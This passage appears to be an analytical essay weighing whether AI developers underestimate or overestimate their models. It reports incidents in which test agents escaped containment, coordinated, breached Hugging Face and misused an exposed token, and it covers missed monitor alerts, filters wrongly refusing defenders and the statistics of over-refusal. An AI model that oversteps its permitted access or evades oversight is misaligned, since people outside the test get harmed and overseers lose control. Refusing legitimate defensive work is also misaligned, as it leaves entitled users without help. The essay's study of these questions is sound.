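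The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also got into a customer's system at another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. These figures come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The intrusion was serious for the companies involved, but nobody has linked it to an injury or lasting damage to the public.

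OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message system, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal software and it stopped working. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the messages without grasping their significance, and restarted the tests.

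Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's own data was affected. Only on 20 July did it find that its own agents were responsible. Its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, OpenAI estimates, but the company had not switched it on for these tests. (That estimate comes from a system OpenAI has since improved, so it may be generous.)

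OpenAI did not expect the intrusion, but much of its error was about the agents' behaviour rather than their capability. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways that OpenAI had not intended, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while doing ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Different instructions would not remove the model's hacking skill, so most of that drop must come from a change in what the model tries to do.

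The rest of the error concerned containment, which is harder to separate from capability. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but they failed because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about, so overestimating the barriers partly meant underestimating the agents. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had also been unable to complete an attack alone, but in July hundreds of agents were sharing discoveries, and a different model was doing most of the work. An accurate test of a single agent could still reveal little about what such a group can do.

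Two smaller incidents are easier to classify. In a test that began on 25 July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Some agents then went beyond the simulated network. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that AISI had identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server reachable from the public internet, but the server did not work as intended and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It had not told the agents clearly what they could do online, so the error concerned their behaviour and the instructions they were given.

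Irregular, the security laboratory that had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, told models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it to them. The name of an invented target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. This was a containment error. The model had the skill Irregular was testing for and did roughly what Irregular had asked.

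| Incident | Assumption that failed | Main error | Upward miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents could not get out or cooperate | Behaviour and containment | In part |
| AISI | Agents would attack only the simulated network | Behaviour | No |
| Irregular | The test had no connection to the internet | Containment | No |

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems during testing. Such incidents do not necessarily mean that anyone underestimated the models. In all three incidents described here, testers had lowered or removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. None shows a developer publicly releasing a model it had underestimated.

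In the July intrusion, AI agents got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, a company with real defences. This weakens the case for dismissing AISI's simulated attacks because they faced no defenders.

### From near misses to severe harm

Mythos Preview's capabilities were clearly underestimated, but this did not lead to harm. The summer's incidents did some harm, though it is not clear that they involved capabilities anyone had underestimated. Concluding that either could lead to a catastrophe requires a further inference. Forlini suggests that another breach might hit a bank or a hospital, which raises the question of how likely that is.

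Each near miss suggests that incidents are more common than people thought, but its mild outcome suggests that a smaller share of them are severe. Suppose an observer had expected one such incident every two years and thought 1% would be severe, making the yearly chance of a severe one about 0.5%. In 2026 the observer learns of five incidents, counting one each for Anthropic and Meta, and none is severe.

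How much the observer should revise their estimates depends on how confident they were in their first guesses. Suppose they give the guess about frequency the same weight as two years of experience, and the guess about severity the same weight as 100 incidents. Under standard formulas, the expected frequency then rises to two a year and the severe share falls to 0.95%. The yearly chance of a severe incident rises to about 1.9%, nearly four times the original figure. If the guess about severity gets the weight of only ten incidents, the chance still rises to about 1.3%.

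These starting figures are invented, and the five cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they involved similar models doing similar tests within a short period. Companies also looked harder for incidents after the Hugging Face disclosure, so part of the apparent increase may come from better reporting. Counting the five as two independent cases would give a chance of about 1%, double the original.

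Five mild incidents are also poor evidence about the tail, because we should expect mild outcomes whether or not the tail is there. If losses followed Taleb's Pareto pattern with $a = 1.15$, only about one incident in 200 would be at least a hundred times as bad as the smallest, and a set of five would include none that bad 97.5% of the time.

The harm stayed small for different reasons in each case. In the AISI case, the outside server did not work and monitoring ended the activity, though only three days after the test began. At Irregular it was luck, because the real website belonged to whoever happened to own a matching name, and that owner could have been a clinic. The Hugging Face agents chose their target because it held information about their test, so they had no comparable reason to attack a bank. Some agents also refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private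 data. OpenAI's monitoring did not limit the damage at Hugging Face, because the company learned what had happened a week too late.

An attacker who wanted to do damage would choose targets differently. The intrusion shows that agents can obtain access that such an attacker could use, which is probably its most important evidence about severe harm. It shows less about how often a publicly available model would help someone obtain that access, because the agents had fewer safeguards and, in some cases, far more computing power than OpenAI's customers get.

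OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works, such incidents will be less frequent at OpenAI than they were in the summer of 2026. Other organisations may not have the same protection. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, and many of the people running them will have no team watching for alerts.

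## Whether overestimation causes too much caution or too little

A developer that overrates its models will pay for some safeguards it does not need, and even small costs add up. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses one legitimate request in a thousand, on a service that answers a billion requests a day, and each refusal wastes ten cents of the user's time. The filter then costs users $36.5 million a year. If its only benefit is preventing a disaster that would cost $1 billion, the $C/L$ rule justifies it only when the yearly chance of that disaster is above about 3.7%.

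The losses that nobody notices may be larger than the visible ones. If a filter stops a biologist from getting help with a vaccine and it arrives a year late, the delay won't appear in any statistics. A few missed discoveries could account for most of the harm from caution, just as a few epidemics could account for most of the harm from carelessness.

If tests can never establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a developer that adds protections to every model it cannot show to be safe may also keep them on harmless models for years. Anthropic's recent practice gives this worry some support. When it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in May 2025, it said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. By 2026, Anthropic had promised in its policy to maintain or improve such protections. Models improved considerably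 in between, so it may have been right to keep them.

This is a serious argument, but it holds only if developers overrate how dangerous their models are, and the evidence usually offered is that they overrate how useful their models are.

### Whether sales talk reaches the safety assessment

OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's testing and safeguards, allow a rough check because they contain both kinds of claim. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* introduces GPT-5.2-Codex as the company's most advanced coding agent yet, then concludes that it falls short of "High" capability in computer security, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards.

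OpenAI had also placed two earlier coding models below High. It found GPT-5-Codex stronger than its predecessors at security tasks, and when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would cross the threshold in the near future. Anthropic, too, had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need the stricter protections. If commercial optimism controlled these assessments, we would expect the companies to have decided sooner that their models needed stricter protections.

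These are only four decisions by two companies, and commercial pressure could also explain them. A High rating obliges a developer to spend money and inconvenience its customers, so the developer may overstate a model's capabilities in advertising while understating them in the safety assessment. In that case, hype would not protect against underestimates.

Companies can also overstate a safety assessment when they publicize a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had shown that the model reached that level. A critic who later found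 the model harmless might then wrongly count OpenAI's assessment as an overestimate.

People can think highly of a model overall and still underestimate one of its skills. After the July intrusion, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable in so many ways that people can lose track of how capable they are in any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). He was boasting about the models in general, but also admitting that OpenAI may have underrated a particular skill.

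The premise that overestimation causes too much caution looks weak, though nobody has tested it properly. However, developers sometimes restrict models without proof of danger, and those decisions show the downsides of caution in practice.

### Caution about text: GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time, but released only a small version. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November. OpenAI, quoted in VentureBeat, said that larger models tended to write more coherently, and that it wanted time to learn from the smaller ones before anyone could misuse the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the policy, describes staged release as a way to analyse risks and benefits between releases.

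When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". There was still some basis for concern, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a study by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which had been public since August. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

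The absence of known misuse campaigns is better evidence than it would have been if OpenAI had withheld everything, because for three months people who wanted to produce fake text had a version almost as convincing as the one still withheld. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, but in hindsight the caution looks unnecessary, at least for the last stage.

The delay also did little harm, since it lasted nine months and others had published larger models before it ended. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to provide a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

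Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release, and his institute had staged the release of its own language model, Grover. But he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", and the publicity is the part of the episode most likely to have damaged OpenAI's credibility.

### Caution about biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The decision about Claude Opus 4 was less clear-cut. Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter protections, called the ASL-3 Standard, unless a model was clearly far enough below a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. It had warned a few months earlier that a coming model might need them.

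The restrictions on users were automatic filters that checked requests and the model's answers, and blocked only a small class of weapons-related material. Anthropic aimed them at long chains of help with making a weapon, not at single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are an enormous file.

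Anthropic said the filters required a moderate amount of extra computation and acknowledged that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. But the company also gained time to develop and refine the protections before it was sure it needed them. It benefited from that time even if Opus 4 was harmless, and a count of false alarms would not include this benefit.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools to complete tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company lacked definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added closer monitoring and stricter refusals in those fields. It then gave GPT-5-Codex the same rating, although people mainly use that model to write software. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the rating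 has hindered biologists or anyone else.

The Active Site trial is the best later evidence on both decisions. It suggests that the danger, at least from beginners, was small in mid-2025.

But the trial was too small to show that the precautions were wasteful. In Righetti's model, its pooled estimate implied 640 extra deaths a year, a loss of about $5.3 billion at the value he assigns to each death. Safeguards across the industry that prevented half of that loss would be worth about $2.7 billion a year, probably far more than the filters and extra computing would cost. At the lower end of the trial's range, models reduce deaths and the safeguards are worth nothing. A developer in 2025 could not know which estimate was closer to the truth, and we still don't know.

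### Caution about computer intrusion: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's caution about GPT-5.3-Codex affected users more visibly. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors to look for signs of an attack. When the monitors found any, the system passed the request to the older, weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI predicted in *Cyber Safety* that this would affect a very small portion of traffic. It acknowledged that the system might reroute requests from developers and security professionals doing legitimate work, and let them regain access by verifying who they were.

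Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on a developer's blog, found dozens of reports that ordinary programming had triggered Codex's cyber-safety monitors. Repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to a weaker model. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that false triggers were locking people out. The problem lasted for months. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), the monitors interrupted people who were writing tests for their own software or looking into a known flaw in a program they used, until OpenAI changed the approval system in August.

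These complaints don't show what share of users were affected, because people whose requests went through had no reason to write in. A few dozen reports are consistent with OpenAI's prediction. The complaints do show that the burden fell heavily on people who defend computers, because their work looks most like an attack.

It is still unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex itself was dangerous, but AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and the July intrusion show how capable its successors soon became. The February precaution may therefore have been early rather than mistaken.

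Installing safeguards too early is less wasteful when capability grows fast. Suppose a developer installs them for a model that can handle tasks only half as long as the dangerous ones. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a successor will need the safeguards in less than five months, so the developer will have used them unnecessarily only until then. After GPT-2, language models took years to become much more useful to propagandists, and a developer that had kept up its restrictions throughout would have restricted its models needlessly for much longer.

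A precautionary rating does not guarantee that a developer is cautious enough, either. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. One reader of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment with Opus 4 because it was only treating the model *as if* it had reached the higher level. If a company's promises apply only to models that have definitely crossed a threshold, calling a model a doubtful case can release the company from some of those promises.

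### When safeguards keep out a defender

The clearest case of harm from a safeguard occurred at Hugging Face in July 2026. Its security team was using a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems. The team tried to have commercial AI models read the log, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A later Hugging Face report, covered by Forlini, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

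The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so no stolen passwords left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to do this during an emergency, but a hospital or a small firm might not have. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, he advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one. He considers a procedure for requesting an exception from a provider no substitute, presumably because the attack would continue while the company waited for an answer.

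Others drew a broader conclusion. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His business depends on open models, though that does not make his claim wrong. In its written account, Hugging Face was more restrained and denied that the episode was an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

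The episode is good evidence that precautions can harm the people they should protect, but it does little to show that developers overrate their models. The providers were right that a model able to analyse an attack might also help to carry one out. They misjudged who was asking, and even a perfectly accurate measurement of the model's capability would not have corrected that mistake.

Precautions that also hinder defenders are harder to justify. Suppose a filter prevents 20% of the damage from AI-assisted attacks but hinders defenders enough to add 5%. The net reduction is 15%, so the probability of danger at which the filter becomes worthwhile rises by a third. A high loss ratio does not remove this problem, because the harm to defenders grows with the severity of the attack. If attackers can easily use an unfiltered model instead, the filter prevents less than 20% of the damage but still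 adds 5%, so it may do more harm than good.

Hugging Face raised this concern when it observed that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". But the attacker was a group of OpenAI's test agents with reduced refusals, so the attack is weak evidence of how often criminals bypass the filters on public models.

Removing the filters would also be risky for the companies. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that someone had defeated Fable's safeguards against computer attacks. Defenders would then have had no access to Fable at all, which is worse for them than a filtered model. It would be more sensible to build a filter that can recognise defenders. OpenAI attempts roughly this with its identity checks, but they help only people who signed up before the emergency.

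### How much caution public policy should require

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against burdensome precautions in general. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to policies that restrict powerful models to a few organisations. They argue that such policies would reduce competition and leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect all their users at once.

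Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers rely too much on safeguards inside the model. A request to write a persuasive email may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model usually cannot tell which. They would place more of the defence elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming email. Hugging Face's experience supports this view, since the blocked requests were harmful only if made by someone with bad intentions.

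Their case is weaker for harms that are difficult to recover from, such as the release of a virus, than for email fraud, where a scanner that misses one attempt can still catch the next. Slow adoption also offers less protection against misuse than against sudden unemployment, because a criminal can use a new tool without waiting for a large organisation to change its habits. Some of their recommendations would still help against biological attacks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works whether or not anyone has underestimated a model.

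Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early, incomplete evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives.

The dilemma is much less severe when a precaution can be undone. Suppose a safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit a month, an unguarded dangerous model causes an expected loss of 200 units a month, and researchers need six months to find out whether a model is dangerous. Guarding the model for those six months causes a loss of 6 units. Leaving it unguarded causes an expected loss of 1,200 units if it is dangerous, so guarding it is better whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%. If the research shows that the model is harmless, the developer can remove the safeguard.

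This works only if the developer does remove it. Repealing a licensing law is harder than switching off a filter, and companies that already hold licences will have a reason to defend the law. O'Shaughnessy's objection to licensing is strongest here. A mistake of too little caution can also be permanent, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight release. The evidence dilemma therefore supports different amounts of caution for different decisions, even when the probability of danger is the same.

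Developers who talk about danger still seem to take too few precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company no longer wanted to stop alone while competitors continued, though it had not concluded that its models were safe. A company in that position can reasonably doubt how much a pause would achieve.

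The change undermines the overcaution argument, which assumes that a developer who believes its models are dangerous will guard them more heavily. How heavily it guards them also depends on its competitors. OpenAI's handling of the July intrusion is further evidence against the assumption, because it suggests that people who believe in a danger can still dismiss a particular alarm as false. The company had called its models potentially dangerous for months, yet its staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

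### What a false alarm does to the next warning

Tornado warnings are the best place to look for that effect outside a laboratory, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. The economist Dan Sutter and a colleague found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes are more likely to kill or injure people where more of the recent local warnings were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Their data covered tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms, a fairly ordinary difference between places, increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

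Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and the meteorologist James Spann told a newspaper he had no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011.

Survey results are more mixed. In one survey, the actual share of false alarms in a county predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of a record they do not know, unless they copy neighbours who ignore sirens. Researchers who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found less reason to worry that false alarms make the public complacent. Casualties are a better measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the economists did not fully account for.

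In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) concludes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. But when a high share of the warnings for a hazard are false alarms, those warnings become less effective at prompting action over time.

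Roulston and Smith work out what this does to the $C/L$ rule. Let $w$ be the lowest probability of danger at which a forecaster issues a warning, and $q$ the share of warnings that people heed. A lower $w$ means more false alarms, so they assume that

$$q = w^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If $\lambda$ is zero, people heed every warning and the usual rule holds. When the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average cost, as a share of $L$, is

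$$J = \frac{1}{2} + q\,\frac{C}{L}\,(1-w) - \frac{q}{2}\,(1-w^2).$$

The first term is the loss if nobody ever acts, since the danger then occurs half the time. The second is the cost of the precautions people take, and the third is the loss those precautions prevent.

With a loss ratio of 100 and a mild intolerance of false alarms ($\lambda = 0.2$), a forecaster who follows the $C/L$ rule warns when the chance of the event reaches 1%. People then heed only 40% of the warnings, and the average cost is about 0.31 of $L$. If the forecaster waits for a 30% chance, people heed 79% of the warnings and the average cost falls to about 0.15 of $L$. Roulston and Smith find that 30% is close to the best threshold in this case, so the $C/L$ rule sets the threshold too low by a factor of about 30.

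If the audience is less tolerant, with $\lambda = 1$, and precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%. The British weather service was using a similar threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, although that looks far too high by the $C/L$ rule.

Dangerous models are probably rare, which weakens this result as an argument against frequent warnings about AI. Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold helps much less when dangers are rare. Suppose instead that the forecaster's probabilities average 1% and that higher ones become exponentially less frequent. With the same loss ratio and intolerance, the best threshold rises only from 1% to 1.2%. Distrust still increases the average cost by about a third, but the forecaster can recover almost none of that by warning less often, because high probabilities are so rare that waiting for them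 means hardly ever giving a warning.

A single warning poses a slightly different problem, because the person giving it may have to be believed again later. Suppose that people will heed this warning, but that if it proves false, the chance that they heed the next one falls by $d$. Suppose also that one real danger of the same size lies ahead, and that a heeded warning would prevent it. A false alarm then costs $C$ now and $dL$ in expected losses later. The warning is worthwhile when $pL > C + (1-p)\,dL$, which gives

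$$p > \frac{C/L + d}{1 + d}.$$

| Fall in the chance that people heed the next warning ($d$) | Threshold at a loss ratio of 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 percentage point | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 percentage points | 10% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

Under the original rule, a large enough loss justifies a warning about almost anything. Here the threshold never falls below $d/(1+d)$, however large the loss, because a greater disaster also makes it more important to be believed next time. This is probably the best argument for restraint in issuing warnings, because it gives people who fear a catastrophe their own reason to avoid false alarms.

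These assumptions favour the argument, though. If the chance of a later danger of that size is only one in ten, a fall of 5 percentage points counts as half a point, and the threshold at a loss ratio of 1,000 is about 0.6%. Staying silent before a real disaster can also destroy credibility. One more tornado warning hardly changes a county's record, so $d$ for a single alarm may be tiny. Each public warning about AI might matter more, because such warnings are rarer and more prominent, but nobody seems to have measured this.

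The formula also applies only when someone else has to act. The filters on Claude Opus 4 work whether or not the public believes the model is dangerous, so a needless filter costs money and annoys some users but doesn't make the next filter less effective. Alerts to the staff supervising a test and appeals to a government do depend on the recipients' trust. A developer worried about its credibility can therefore be quicker to add quiet safeguards than to make public announcements. OpenAI combined a safeguard with a public announcement when it released GPT-2.

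### Why people may warn too little

Advising people to raise fewer alarms would make matters worse if those who see a danger already hold back for fear of looking foolish. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants that suggest they do. The participants expected others to blame them for alarmism and wasted resources if they warned of an unlikely danger that did not materialise.

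In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Asked how likely they were to give a warning, on a scale from 1 to 7, those whose names would be public averaged 4.56 and those who could stay anonymous averaged 5.25. In another study, 500 AI researchers answered questions about warning the public of dangers from AI. They worried more about criticism when the danger was severe but unlikely (3.56) than when it was smaller but likely (2.96), although the question described the two as equally important to prepare for.

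These differences are modest, and the participants were imagining a decision that had no real consequences for them. Even with their names attached, they leaned slightly towards giving the warning. AI company executives may also face different incentives, since a frightening announcement can serve as advertising. The findings probably apply better to an employee who privately thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and has to say so in a meeting the week before its release.

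The fear of blame is realistic. Caviola and colleagues found that judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn harder to justify if the danger had not come true, even though the person giving the warning could not have known that it wouldn't. People also became more willing to speak once someone else had warned first, so an early warning can be valuable beyond its direct effect on policy.

Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. This protects the expert but gives the audience less information for judging whether the warning deserves attention. A simpler remedy is to state the probability. In another of the studies, people whose warnings did not come true kept more trust if they had said at the start that the danger was unlikely. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that people in earlier experiments made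 better decisions, though still not the best possible ones, when they got numerical risks instead of a single best guess.

Like the villagers in Woods's story, some listeners will take a 5% chance of a wolf as a claim that there is one, however the boy phrases it. But a stated probability at least leaves a record that others can check. OpenAI came close to stating one in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it said that it could not rule the danger out. That statement would still be true if the model turned out to be harmless, whereas Altman's announcement that the model "hits 'high'" would turn out to be wrong.

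## What evidence would decide the question

The dispute turns on a few numbers that are still poorly measured. Let $u$ be the share of deployments in which a model has an upward miss in a dangerous domain that testing left uncorrected. Let $L$ be the average loss from such a deployment, counting those that lead to no harm, and let $C$ be the cost of one precaution. If the precaution prevents a fraction $e$ of the loss, applying it to every model is worthwhile when

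$$u\,e\,L > C.$$

People who worry about underestimates of capability should worry less if retests of released models keep confirming developers' conclusions, or if most models that exceeded their assessments had strong safeguards anyway. The second finding would support the claim that extra safeguards protect against the rare underestimates. People who think developers are too cautious should reconsider if retests find even a few dangerous models that were released with weak safeguards. Their case would also be weaker if filters were shown to hinder users very little, but stronger if filters were shown to delay important research.

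### What a clean record can show

Suppose developers have deployed 50 models and none had an uncorrected upward miss in a dangerous domain. If each deployment independently had a probability $u$ of such a miss, the probability of this clean record would be $(1-u)^{50}$. That is 61% when $u$ is 1%, and still 22% when $u$ is 3%. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, we set the probability to 5%:

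$$(1-u)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The 95% upper bound is 5.8%, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

For $n$ deployments, taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $u$ is small, $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging drug side effects, describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

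At a loss ratio of 100, a fully effective precaution is worth taking when the chance of danger is above 1%. After 50 clean deployments, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still almost 6%. It would take 299 clean deployments to bring the bound below 1%, and there may not yet be that many models worth counting. Epoch AI calibrated its index of general capability on about 165 models, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. If all 165 had been clean, the upper bound would be 1.8%.

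A developer who wants to minimise expected loss needs a best estimate of the rate, not just an upper bound. If we start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, our average estimate after 50 clean deployments is 1/52, or 1.9%. Another standard starting point, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near the extremes and leads to 0.5/51, or 0.98%. At a loss ratio of 100, the first estimate justifies the precaution and the second falls just short, so the decision depends on what we assumed before looking at the record. Someone with good independent reasons to think upward misses are very rare could reasonably do without the precaution, but that decision would depend mostly on those reasons rather than on the 50 deployments.

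Evidence of danger accumulates much faster than evidence of safety. If the true miss rate were 1%, three or more misses among 50 deployments would occur only 1.4% of the time, so three would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. One miss raises the number of deployments needed to bring the 95% upper bound on the rate below 1% from 299 to 473.

### Why successive models are not independent draws

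The calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of an upward miss, but developers build each new model to be more capable than the last. A model that could not have helped anyone make a virus is poor evidence about one that might. If the rate of upward misses started at 0.1% and doubled after every ten models, there would be a 73% chance of seeing none in the first 50 models. Yet the rate for the next ten would be 3.2%, more than three times the threshold at a loss ratio of 100.

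Models can also share errors, because a developer may test several with the same tools and staff, so a weakness in the tests affects all of them. If 50 models belonged to ten families of five, and the tests either worked for a whole family or failed for all of it, the record would contain only ten independent cases and the upper bound would be 26%.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have a similar problem when they want to count miles driven with earlier software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), data from earlier versions is unlikely to support a claim about the reliability of machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how the components work. Engineers who do reuse old evidence need an extra assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines failure-free driving from different seasons, but the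 assessor must first state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. For AI models, the equivalent assumption is that the new model is no more likely than the old one to conceal a dangerous capability, which a developer who has just trained a much stronger model has little reason to believe.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who doubts that a program's runs are independent. If the assessor is not confident enough at the start, they can eventually become less confident as the program keeps running without failure, because a long clean run would also be expected from a program whose failures come in clusters, before the first cluster arrives.

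*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts trends fitted to past failures as a planning tool but argues against basing safety decisions directly on them. Bova's simulations illustrate why, because their estimates become accurate but don't stay accurate once models become too capable for the tests to measure.

### What the record leaves out

Some underestimates may never come to light, although we have assumed so far that they all do. Someone has to discover that a model can do more than its developer believed, and a criminal who discovers it has good reason to keep quiet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Time matters for AI models too, because people have had little chance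 to discover what a model released last month can do.

*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary there is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

If only a fraction $f$ of upward misses is discovered, a clean record bounds $fu$, the rate of discovered misses. The bound on $u$, the rate of all upward misses, is then $1/f$ times what it would be if every miss were discovered. With 50 clean deployments and one miss in five discovered, the upper bound on $u$ rises from 5.8% to 29%. The table shows about how many clean deployments are needed to bring the bound below the threshold for a precaution.

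| Loss ratio | Threshold | Clean deployments needed if every miss comes to light | If one miss in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 150 |
| 100 | 1% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

A catastrophe would be harder to overlook than an unused capability, so the record of very large losses is probably more complete than the record of unused capabilities, even if investigators could not always trace an epidemic to a model. But that record is a poor basis for estimating $L$ when losses have fat tails. In a Pareto distribution, the worst fraction $q$ of incidents causes a share $q^{1-1/a}$ of the total loss. With $a = 1.15$, the worst 2% cause about 60% of it, and a set of 50 incidents has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The average loss in a set without them would probably be far below $L$.

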